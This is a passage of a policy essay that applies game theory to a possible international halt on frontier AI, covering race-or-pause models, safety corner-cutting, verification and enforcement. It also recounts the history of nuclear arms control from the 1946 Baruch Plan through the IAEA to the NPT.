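### How much a leader has to fear catastrophe

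*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison mathematically. Two countries each decide whether to race or pause. A safe victory is worth 1 and, if the winner takes all, defeat is worth 0. A country that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, a loss that would cost both countries C. The 15 percent is based on surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of disasters on that scale.

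Suppose the countries are equally capable. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory, worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82 percent under the paper's first settings. Racing is then worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is more than 0.5 when C is below about 1.6. Two leaders who fear catastrophe less than that are in a prisoner's dilemma. When C is between 1.6 and about 8.9, they are in a stag hunt. Above 8.9, a country does better by pausing even if its rival is racing.

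So if a leader thinks losing control would be twice as bad as winning would be good, that leader should be willing to stop as long as the other side does. MIRI's researchers expect extinction and would presumably set C high enough that they would stop even without an agreement.

These figures change if one country has a lead. Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both raced or both paused. If the leader pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent by racing, so it will race unless C is at least 3.7. The leader prefers to pause, whatever the laggard does, once C is above about 1. When C is between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races. This complicates Anthropic's plan to get well ahead and then use the time for safety, unless the chip controls prevent the laggard from racing.

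Pausing becomes easier when the loser keeps more of the value of winning. If the loser keeps 30 percent of it, the thresholds for two equal countries fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. The thresholds also fall when a small advantage in speed is less likely to decide the race.

The model makes a pause look better than it might in reality. It assumes that when both countries pause, one of them still ends up with a perfectly safe superintelligence, and neither loses anything by waiting. MIRI's halt might last for decades, and a leader who wants new medicines or economic growth soon would see that as a serious drawback. The paper is also a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

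RAND researchers have built related models. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) also accounts for the returns a country earns along the way and its beliefs about when general AI will arrive. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and the spread of the technology, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

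### Cutting corners on safety

Developers who keep racing still choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and picks a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if a rival builds one, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams.

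Suppose none of the n teams knows its own ability or its rivals'. All choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and taking victory from a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The expected gain equals the expected loss when s = µ/(e × n).

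With two teams, and both µ and enmity (e) equal to 1, the safety level and the chance of disaster are both one half. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity between two teams falls by half, they take every precaution and the risk disappears. Proposals to merge the leading projects or limit how much the winner can take from the loser would tend to reduce enmity.

In this model, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent if the two bitter rivals learn how able they both are, because those who find themselves level cut safety to get ahead. That seems to be an argument against letting inspectors into laboratories, but *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Trager, Emery-Xu and Park, 2024) offers a less gloomy result. States that learn about each other may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drop their precautions.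 On balance, the race is safer when everyone's ability is public than when each state knows only its own, except where a small lead almost guarantees victory. According to the paper, overestimating a rival can also be dangerous, since it may lead a state to put too much into speed.

These findings concern knowledge of the parties' abilities, whereas inspectors check compliance. If inspectors reported only whether a country had exceeded a limit on training, its rival would learn little about who was ahead. But if they also described the country's models, they could set off the race that the limit was meant to prevent.

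Armstrong and his co-authors also assume that, when enmity is at its highest, a rival's victory is at least as bad for a team as a disaster. A leader who regards extinction as far worse than defeat would take more care than they predict.

The size of the gap between rivals also matters. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard does not use a risky technology before catching up with the leader if the laggard is fairly weak or the two are only moderately hostile. The situation is more worrying when the laggard is capable and the two are bitter enemies.

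*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) shows that trading access for restraint can sometimes be self-enforcing in such a race. The laggard gives up one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being first is very valuable, though, this works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. Presumably a laggard close behind has too good a chance of winning to give up the technology, while a leader far ahead has little to fear and no need to share. If China really is only months behind, as Hassabis says, it may be too close for this bargain.

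### Why slow detection weakens an agreement

An agreement can hold even in a prisoner's dilemma if the parties expect to face each other again, because each can punish the other later. If the countries choose once a year and the payoffs are those in the table, each gets 3 a year while both comply. A country that cheats gets 5 a year until its rival notices. After that, both race permanently and each gets 1 a year.

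Let d be the weight a country gives to next year compared with this one. If d is 0.9, the country values a benefit next year at 90 percent of the same benefit now. Impatience lowers d, and so does the chance that the agreement won't last another year.

Complying forever is worth 3/(1 − d). Cheating for k years before the rival notices is worth (5 × (1 − d^k) + 1 × d^k)/(1 − d). Compliance is at least as good when d^k is 0.5 or more. In general, if T is the payoff for cheating, R for mutual restraint and P for mutual racing, the condition is:

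d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

If the rival notices cheating after one year, a d of 0.5 is enough for a country to comply. If the rival takes four years, d has to be about 0.84. A country with a d of 0.6 gets 7.5 from complying. It would get only 6.5 from cheating if its rival noticed within a year, but 11.2 if the rival took four years, so it would comply in the first case and cheat in the second. Faster detection can therefore make up for impatience. A more patient country, with a d of 0.9, will comply as long as its rival would notice cheating within six years.

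Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives essentially the same condition and shows that lopsided agreements are harder to keep. If a deal gives one country 4 a year and the other 2, and the rival notices cheating after a year, the favoured country will keep the deal if its d is at least 0.25, while the other needs a d of at least 0.75. China would therefore be more tempted to cheat on an agreement that froze an American lead in AI than on an even one.

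### When a cheat wins a lasting lead

All of this assumes that rivals can still punish a cheater effectively once they catch it, but a state that secretly built a superintelligence might be too strong to punish. If it could still get 2 each year after its rivals found out, the right-hand side of the condition would rise from 0.5 to 0.67. If it could get 3, the right-hand side would be 1, and any country that gave the future even slightly less weight than the present would cheat. If it could get more than 3, even a perfectly patient country would cheat, because cheating would beat compliance in every year.

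Fearon notes the same problem in civil wars. A faction that takes over the government can use a single betrayal to destroy its opponents or weaken them for good, so the threat of retaliation no longer protects a power-sharing deal. Frontier AI may pose the same problem, depending on whether an early lead lasts, and people who study AI disagree about that.

If a cheat's lead would last, the others have to act within the breakout time, which is how long the cheat needs to reach the forbidden capability. Suppose a secret project needs two years to gain an unbeatable lead. Discovering it after eighteen months does little good if governments then argue for a year about sanctions. Some proposals include sabotage because it can be faster. MIRI's draft also sets its limits far below the level its authors think dangerous, because a country that starts with only small clusters of chips would need longer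 to build something decisive.

A government may also treat cheating as a single gamble. Suppose it gains G if nobody catches it and loses L if somebody does, compared with complying. If the chance of being caught is p, cheating is worth (1 − p) × G − p × L on average. Compliance is at least as good when:

p ≥ G/(G + L)

If a party gains 10 by cheating undetected (G) and loses 30 if it is caught and punished (L), inspectors need to catch a quarter of violations to deter it. If G is 100, they need to catch 77 percent. These figures assume that every party caught is punished. If the United States or China could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment half the time and keep its gains, inspectors would have to catch 50 percent of violations to deter it when G is 10. Raising L would also help, but only if other governments were willing to carry out the threat.

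### Inspectors who see too much

The world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals could have saved much of that by agreeing to arm less. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why they rarely agree, because a state could in principle ease that fear by letting the other side inspect everything. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why states often refuse such inspection.

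In one model, one state can secretly arm and the other can monitor it. The first state receives concessions for not arming and loses them if the other catches it arming. Inspections must reveal enough for the monitoring state to be confident it would detect cheating, but not so much that it would do better to use what it has learned to attack. If the monitoring state needs more access than the other can safely allow, they cannot make a deal.

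Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible, even if one side could quickly build a decisive weapon and the other could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the slower side would see the cheating at once and respond as fast as it would have without a deal, so signing would not make it more vulnerable.

This result seems to contradict the problem of the lasting lead, but it assumes that the agreement does not slow the response. A halt to frontier AI probably would slow it. A country that had given up its chips and let its research teams disperse would need time to rebuild both, while a country that cheated would already be at work. An agreement that let laboratories keep their staff and equipment would be safer for the honest party, but it would shorten the breakout time.

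Arms control between the world wars offers some support for the trade-off between reassurance and exposure. The great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build and were easy for spies to see. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so an agreement on air forces would have needed inspectors inside the factories. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. France might then have stopped believing that Britain could defend it.

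Both superpowers had similar fears. In a conversation Fearon recounts, the American diplomat Averell Harriman assured Nikita Khrushchev that inspectors would not spy. Khrushchev replied that a mouse let into a room with cheese in it will go for the cheese.

In the early 1980s, American negotiators asked for "anytime anywhere" inspections to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, which were mobile and could escape satellites. They later realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American factories. The 1987 treaty allowed much narrower inspections. A sensor at one missile plant showed whether a departing missile was the banned type, without revealing the designs of permitted missiles.

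Coe and Vaynman also use the Iraqi case. The arms races they discuss account for almost 40 percent of world military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending was caused by fear of inspectors. The documents show that officials worried about exposure, but they also had other reasons for refusing, and some may have used the worry as an excuse.

The theory suggests that AI will be difficult to limit by agreement. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be most intrusive where a capability is small, quick to deploy or similar to civilian technology, so cyber weapons, for example, are harder to limit than warships. A data centre is large, but the software inside it is what matters, and that software may be next to military work and commercial secrets. One solution is a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state has complied. Both sides would have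 to trust the inspector to report cheating and to keep out the other side's spies.

### Why a long future makes bargaining harder

The parties have to settle an agreement's terms before anyone can keep or break it. Fearon argues that scholars who treated cooperation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma mostly overlooked this step. The United States and China might both prefer a limit on AI to an open race but disagree about whether it should preserve the current American lead. The longer the agreement is likely to last, the more reason they have to bargain hard over its terms.

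He models the negotiation as a war of attrition. Two deals are possible, each state prefers a different one, and both are worse off without an agreement until one gives in. In his example, each state's preferred deal is 20 percent better for it than the other deal, and both governments discount the future by 10 percent a year. The average delay is then at most one year, and there is at least a 63 percent chance that they agree within that time. If the same states discounted the future by only 5 percent, the longest average delay would double to two years, so the patience that makes an agreement easier to enforce can also delay it.

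Fearon's model allows only two possible deals, and he concedes that states which could offer any compromise might agree at once. He also illustrates the theory with cases rather than testing it systematically, because it is hard to measure how much a government values the future.

His main case is the arms race of the 1950s, on which he disagrees somewhat with Coe and Vaynman. He accepts that monitoring was difficult but thinks the bigger obstacle to an agreement was that American leaders expected better terms later. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, wrote in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not keep up indefinitely, and that America should not give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return.

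Anthropic's advice to build a lead before negotiating follows the same reasoning. China can reason in the opposite direction and wait until it has caught up. They can both sincerely want a limit and still have reason to postpone it. The risks of waiting also differ from those in an ordinary trade dispute, because a race that goes wrong during the talks could leave nothing to negotiate about.

A short, renewable agreement would lower the stakes, since the losing side could hope to do better next time. It would also weaken enforcement, because a party near the end of an agreement has less future cooperation to lose. Fearon thinks that quarrels over terms look more important than cheating partly because states do not negotiate seriously when they expect that they could never enforce a deal, which leaves scholars no serious negotiations to observe in those cases. The absence of talks about an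 AI halt could therefore reflect doubts about verification as well as a lack of interest.

Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary (2026). This fits poorly with the repeated-game model, in which a government's doubts about the future make an agreement harder to keep.

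### Making it costly to stay outside

An agreement among more than two countries also has to attract members, because any country that stays out can enjoy the safety created by the others' restraint without changing its own behavior. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett studied how environmental treaties deal with this problem and drew much of his evidence from the Montreal Protocol of 1987. That treaty and its amendments phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people everywhere whether or not their governments have signed.

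The Montreal Protocol bars its members from trading ozone-depleting chemicals, and some products that contain them, with countries outside it. Suppose that staying out saves a country 30 units but loses it 1 unit of trade for each member. The country does better to join only once there are more than 30 members, and each country that joins increases the loss for those still outside. Every country eventually joined, though the trade penalties were not the only reason, because richer members also pay into a fund that helps developing countries switch to substitutes.

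Barrett stresses that members must be willing to carry out such a threat. In the ozone case they had a reason to, because without the trade ban, production could have moved to countries outside the agreement and undone the members' own cuts. Members of an AI agreement would have the same reason to ban sales of advanced chips to outsiders, since the ban keeps unsafe training from moving abroad.

But an agreement on AI would be harder to sustain than the one on ozone. Industry could replace the ozone-destroying chemicals at a tolerable cost, and no country expected to dominate the world by continuing to use them. A trade penalty large enough to sway a small country may do little to deter one that expects AI to bring it that kind of power. Penalties also tend to be poorly enforced. In 2000, Daniel Drezner found that economic sanctions imposed by groups of countries failed more because of poor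 enforcement than because of disputes over terms. Private traders evaded the sanctions, and governments that had promised to take part backed out.

### Real payoffs and what leaders believe

The payoffs in the table are invented, and changing a single 5 to a 2 turned one game into the other. Fearon complains that most of the work in such theories is arguing over which payoffs are right, and that the theory itself offers no guidance on this. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* has the same problem. We can calculate that two equal rivals should switch from racing to a stag hunt when C passes 1.6, but nobody has measured how Xi Jinping or Donald Trump compares a catastrophe with a victory.

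Roussel and colleagues respond that the danger leaders perceive is what matters, and that this perception has been rising. They point to open letters by researchers, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain that year. This shows that the subject has reached governments, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous they think AI is. A government gives up almost nothing by signing a declaration, and Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office.

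Leaders can also see the payoffs differently. Suppose Beijing believes that an unsafe victory would be worthless, while Washington believes it can control whatever it builds. Washington will race, and once Beijing knows this, its best reply is to race too, even if, as in a stag hunt, it would prefer to hold back if Washington did. For both to hold back, each leader has to be convinced of the danger and believe that the other is convinced.

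These models also all treat each country as a single player, although its companies, armies and ministries have payoffs of their own. Roussel and colleagues admit that a president facing an election may give quick results more weight than the nation's long-term interest warrants.

Even direct contact between governments may not reveal what the other side fears. Before the 2003 war, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors largely because he thought their visits would help the United States overthrow him, according to Coe and Vaynman. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

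## How rivals came to accept nuclear inspection, 1946 to 1970

In 1946 the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none. They negotiated over international control of atomic energy in the second half of that year but failed to agree. Yet both helped to found the IAEA in 1957, and in the 1960s they drafted the NPT together. The 1946 plans would have taken the bomb away from everybody. The later agreements sent inspectors into other countries and left both rivals' arsenals alone, which is what the two governments wanted by then.

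### Why inspection alone looked hopeless

American leaders had selfish reasons to consider giving up their monopoly on atomic weapons. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no adequate defence against these weapons existed and that no country could remain the only one to have them. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, recount that Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, had warned a year earlier that other countries could catch up within four years. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, took a hard line until he realised that the bomb was not helping him in talks with the Soviet Union.

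Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, chaired them. The best known was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that built the bomb. In March, the consultants produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946).

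The consultants first tried to design an inspection system for countries that ran their own nuclear industries but promised not to build bombs. They concluded unanimously that no such system could provide security. Uranium goes through much the same stages whether it is meant for a power station or a bomb, so a country could legally own nearly everything it needed to make a bomb, and inspectors would have to work out what it intended. They would have to watch every stage from the mine onwards. By one estimate, a single plant that enriched uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors, who would question staff of every rank. Officials would also have to keep track of where scientists worked, and probably students too.

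Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants doubted that good scientists would want to do this policing. They also expected an agency that did no research to fall behind and miss plants that worked on principles its inspectors had never heard of. Finally, they worried that a ban inspectors could not check reliably might drive countries to break it, because a government that suspects its neighbour of secretly building a bomb has a strong reason to start building one too.

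The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could still operate power stations and research reactors under licence. A government that opened its own uranium mine would be breaking the law whatever it planned to do with the ore, so inspectors would no longer have to prove intent. The consultants called such a breach a "red light". The Authority would also carry out research, including on weapons, which would keep its staff well informed and make the jobs more attractive.

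MIRI's rule against undeclared chip clusters works the same way, though the 1946 plan went further and would have made governments hand over the nuclear industry itself.

The consultants also wanted the Authority to spread its plants among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would still have plants on theirs. A seizure would warn everyone, and that government would still need time to turn the material into weapons. But the Authority would have no army, so the other countries would have to use that time to respond.

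The consultants based part of the plan on the belief that the Authority could "denature" nuclear fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb, which would make it safe to distribute. Zaidi and Dafoe note that this is not technically possible. Had governments adopted the plan, they would have drawn the line between safe and dangerous activities in the wrong place.

### Which side would go first

The consultants left the timetable to later negotiation because they thought it would affect whether countries accepted the plan but not whether it worked. They reassured American readers that the bomb plants would remain in the United States throughout the transition, so America would still be ahead if the plan collapsed halfway. That was a good argument in Washington, but it gave Moscow a reason to be afraid.

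Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and changed the proposal. He announced his changes on 14 June in the speech now known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He left more of the mining and refining to private companies, demanded fixed penalties for violations, and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape those penalties.

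Baruch wanted to abolish the veto so that countries could act quickly against a violator. He estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants could build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate. He was right that a violator with a veto has less to fear. But his critics, who included Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann, thought the veto hardly mattered. In their view, if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to act against it, but only war was likely to stop it, and removing the veto would not make them more willing to fight. Delegates applauded the speech but privately called the clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *International: Faces to the Sun*.

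Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that reversed the order of the steps. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, the treaty would keep the veto and require countries to outlaw atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months, and pass national laws against violations within six.

| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
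|---|---|---|
| First step | Set up the Authority and survey the world's uranium and thorium | Ban atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Disposal once controls are working | Destruction within three months |
| Punishment | Fixed international penalties, with no veto | National laws; Security Council action, subject to the veto |
| Who is exposed during the change | The Soviet Union, which reveals its resources while America keeps its bombs | The United States, which disarms before anyone can check what others are building |

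Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, saw why Moscow would object to the order of steps in Baruch's plan. He wrote that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on with the game. The survey could also have revealed targets for American bombers. Several American generals favoured a preventive war, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had long been close to pacifism, called for the United States to threaten one.

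The United States also had secrets to protect. It had fewer than 20 bombs as late as 1947, and an inspector who learned this would have known how little it could do in a war. Its troops were going home from Europe while Soviet forces stayed. The US Energy Department history *International Control* (OSTI) explains that, in those circumstances, Washington would not give up its deterrent without adequate controls. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between reassurance and exposure therefore applied to both governments, and each could reasonably regard the other's proposal as dangerous even if its rival was sincere.

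Neither side changed its position much. In July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. On 31 December the Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals went no further because Moscow could veto them in the Security Council.

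### Whether the rivals could have agreed in 1946

Historians disagree about how sincere the offers were. In its introduction to a study in the early 1970s, a House of Representatives subcommittee called the American plan an early, serious attempt at control. Shane Maddock, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, has suggested that Baruch designed it as propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe think that by mid-1946 the American government had lost whatever hope it had, and that both sides were negotiating largely for show.

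The Soviet record has become clearer since researchers gained access to Stalin's papers, which the historian David Holloway describes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October 1946 a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation warned that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose any kind of verification. Stalin then told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved a proposal for special inspection bodies under the Security Council. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered periodic inspection of nuclear plants but would not let an international authority own them.

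These concessions show that the Soviet government could accept inspection in principle. But Holloway doubts that Stalin considered an agreement possible or desirable, since Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. Gromyko wrote forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb and knew Truman would not give up his either.

It is unclear whether different leaders could have done better. Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Zaidi and Dafoe believe Roosevelt would probably have handled the matter differently from Truman. But Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that Truman began his presidency more willing to cooperate with Moscow than Roosevelt had been at the end of his.

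Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had so many causes that better diplomacy would not have prevented it. Inspection threatened Soviet security, and the two countries were also quarrelling over Europe and Iran. They think an agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as leaders who worried far more about a long arms race, or roughly equal forces, which could have allowed the two sides to make matching concessions. If China really is only months behind in AI, a deal might be easier in this respect than it was in 1946.

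Overconfidence also made agreement harder, because American officials who expected their nuclear lead to last saw less reason to trade it away. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Carl Robichaud recounts in Asterisk that a 1949 US intelligence report put the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb at 1950. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

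Zaidi and Dafoe see some encouragement in this history for people trying to control other powerful technologies. Less than a year after Hiroshima, the US government proposed putting a whole industry under international management, an idea that would have sounded absurd before the war. Hard-headed officials supported it as well as idealists. But much of their support depended on America giving up very little, and it vanished when Moscow rejected their terms. Domestic politics also hindered the plan. Scientists who might have improved it spent much of 1946 lobbying over who should control atomic energy at home, and Truman soon regretted choosing Baruch.

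### Atoms for Peace

By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain both had the bomb, and the United States could no longer hope to control the technology by keeping it secret. In December, President Eisenhower proposed a more modest plan, Atoms for Peace, to the United Nations. Countries with nuclear material would give some of it to an international agency, which would make it available for medicine, farming and electricity. The plan did not require any country to give up its bombs first, or the Soviet Union to open its whole industry to inspectors.

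Eisenhower had worked out how this would serve American interests. He noted in his diary that the United States had so much more material than the Soviet Union that it could contribute two or three times as much and still improve its relative position. A generous offer would also win friends abroad and create customers for American reactors.

The Soviet government was suspicious of the plan and at first would not negotiate unless every country renounced the use of nuclear weapons. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, also warned the Americans, correctly, that power reactors would produce material for bombs, and argued that the plan could therefore spread the danger it was supposed to reduce. But Moscow dropped its condition and joined the negotiations because it wanted contact with foreign scientists, influence in the new agency, and a way to prevent the United States from dominating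 nuclear energy around the world.

Countries without nuclear industries mostly wanted fuel, reactors and training, and were less keen on the inspectors who would come with them. India led the opposition. Its chief negotiator, Homi Bhabha, objected that a poor country that accepted help would have to open its plants to inspection, while a country that could manage without help would not. The Soviet Union supported India and other developing countries, partly to win their friendship.

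The IAEA's Statute, which came into force in July 1957, combined the two demands. Article II requires the agency to promote the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes. Article XII lets it apply safeguards to the plants it assists, starting with a review of their designs. If a country breaks the rules, the agency can cut off its help and ask for its materials back. India worried most about the storage of surplus plutonium, and France and Switzerland brokered a compromise that let countries keep what they needed for peaceful work.

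Countries gained access to nuclear technology in exchange for restraint, but they had to accept very little restraint. The IAEA could inspect only what it had supplied or what governments chose to place under its safeguards. A country could accept a reactor under inspection and build an uninspected one next door. The agency's first detailed safeguards rules, in 1961, covered only fairly small reactors.

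The agency also had little to offer, because the fuel bank Eisenhower had imagined was never created. Governments preferred to deal directly with the United States, which signed agreements with dozens of countries, or with other suppliers, some of which asked for less in return. In 1956 Canada supplied India with a research reactor in exchange for a promise of peaceful use, but without international inspection. India used that reactor to make the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion. An agency that offers access in exchange for restraint can demand only as much as the most lenient supplier does. Free Chinese AI models could weaken Altman's forum in the same way.

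Still, the founding of the IAEA led to foreign inspections of nuclear sites, which neither side had achieved in 1946. Inspectors visited a handful of sites at first, and governments got used to the visits. The superpowers could agree to inspections because they did not affect the balance between them.

### What the NPT exchanged

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might be able to build nuclear weapons by the 1970s. According to Robichaud's essay in Asterisk, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had sent him a secret study that named eight likely newcomers within ten years, among them Sweden, Japan, India and West Germany. McNamara also expected the cost of a bomb to fall to between a half and a fifth of its level at the time, so that many more countries could afford one. China tested its first bomb the following year.

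Moscow was most afraid of a West German bomb. For several years Washington had been promoting a NATO nuclear fleet with crews from several countries, including West Germany, and the Soviet Union refused to sign any treaty that permitted it. Once the United States dropped the idea, the two governments quickly agreed on the central promises. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts to the disarmament conference in Geneva, with the article on inspection still blank. Other countries, especially Mexico, then pressed for more in return and got firmer promises about peaceful technology and disarmament.

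Countries began signing the treaty in July 1968, and it came into force in March 1970. The last of its eleven articles deals only with formalities.

| Article | What it provides | Who chiefly wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Countries with nuclear weapons must not give them to anyone, or help countries without them to make them | The superpowers, each worried about the other's allies |
| II | Countries without nuclear weapons must not make or acquire them | The superpowers, and countries afraid of their neighbours |
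| III | Countries without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material; exporters must require safeguards on what they sell them | The superpowers |
| IV | Every member may use nuclear energy peacefully, and those able to help others must do so | Countries without nuclear weapons |
| V | Countries with nuclear weapons must share any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions | Countries without nuclear weapons |
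| VI | All members must negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards disarmament | Countries without nuclear weapons |
| VII | Groups of countries may declare their regions free of nuclear weapons | Latin American countries in particular |
| VIII | Members may amend the treaty and review it every five years | Countries that wanted to check on progress |
| IX | A "nuclear-weapon state" is one that exploded a device before 1967 | The five that had done so |
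| X | A member may leave with three months' notice; after 25 years, members decide how long to extend the treaty | Countries wary of a permanent promise |

Article III went much further than the Statute because it also covered material a country had produced itself. The five nuclear powers were exempt, and West German and Japanese companies complained that inspectors might learn their commercial secrets while American and British competitors escaped inspection. In response, the United States and Britain offered to open their own civilian plants to the IAEA. The offer was a small concession because it excluded anything to do with weapons.

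Article IV made membership more attractive by allowing countries to enrich uranium or extract plutonium for peaceful purposes under safeguards. But either ability gives a country most of what it needs to build a bomb. Robichaud points out that a member can obey the rules and still be one small step from a weapon. A member that then decides to leave has to wait only three months, a much weaker exit rule than the one in MIRI's draft for AI.

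Article VI sets no date for disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on limiting missiles in 1969, but their arsenals continued to grow. At the end of the Cold War they had 57,000 nuclear weapons between them, by Robichaud's count. Countries without the bomb complained about this at successive review conferences, yet almost all of them stayed, and in 1995 they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. They must have had other reasons for staying or found the alternatives worse.

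A promise from their neighbours was probably one such reason. Two countries that would both rather do without the bomb may still build it if each fears the other will, as in the stag hunt. Robichaud argues that by joining the NPT and a nuclear-free zone, a country could credibly show its neighbours that it was not seeking the bomb. On this view, members mainly gained other countries' restraint in return for their own.

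### A shared interest in keeping others out

Another explanation gives much less credit to the bargain in the treaty. In an earlier article, *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers colluded to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Each had an interest in stopping its allies as well as its enemies, because an ally with the bomb might ignore its protector's advice or drag it into a nuclear war. But a superpower that restrained only its own allies would weaken its own side, so it needed to know that its rival was doing the same.

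The superpowers had stronger means of persuasion than the IAEA. The United States promised to defend countries in Europe and Asia that gave up nuclear ambitions, and the Soviet Union suppressed such ambitions in the Warsaw Pact, its alliance in eastern Europe. Robichaud calls these arrangements transactional. Jonathan Hunt, whose book *The Nuclear Club* he cites, has found such bargains within alliances alongside the treaty's grand bargain.

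In 1971 the United States withdrew a division of about 20,000 troops from South Korea. President Park Chung-hee, who doubted that the Americans would stay, began a secret nuclear weapons programme and arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium. American officials warned him that he was risking the alliance and American help for his nuclear power programme. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and cancelled the French purchase early in 1976.

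Taiwan started its programme after China's nuclear test in 1964, and continued it in secret after ratifying the NPT in 1970. American pressure forced it to stop working on plutonium extraction in the late 1970s. In 1988, after a senior Taiwanese scientist passed information to the CIA, the United States made it shut down the research reactor at the centre of the programme. In both cases the government worked towards a bomb after signing the treaty, and gave way when the country that protected it threatened to withdraw its support.

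The countries that went ahead with nuclear weapons also fit this explanation fairly well. India, Pakistan, South Africa and Israel had no protector whose guarantee they fully trusted, and North Korea tested its first bomb after the Soviet Union had collapsed. But a superpower could not always control its allies. Moscow stopped helping China's weapons programme in 1959, and China built the bomb anyway. France built its own against American wishes while it belonged to NATO.

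Collusion and the treaty's bargain can both help explain why states accepted inspection. A government may find it easier to give in to an ally's pressure when it can present the decision as joining a worldwide treaty, and safeguards gave Washington information that it could use in private. Their relative importance matters for AI, however, because if states accepted inspection mainly because of protection and pressure, an agency that offers only AI models and technical help is copying the less effective part of the arrangement.

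### Countries that stopped themselves

Pressure from a protector explains less about Sweden, a neutral country with one of the most advanced programmes of any that stopped. Its scientists had been working on nuclear weapons since 1945, and its officers wanted small ones to use against a Soviet invasion. But the governing Social Democrats were split, and the party's women's organisation strongly opposed the bomb. The bomb would also have taken money from the rest of the armed forces, and many officers lost their enthusiasm when they saw the cost. The government put off the decision through the 1960s, then signed the NPT in 1968.

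Even so, the United States influenced Sweden's decision. Sweden could buy American reactor fuel cheaply if it accepted conditions on its use, and many Swedish leaders privately expected American help if the Soviet Union attacked. It is hard to say what they would have done without that expectation.

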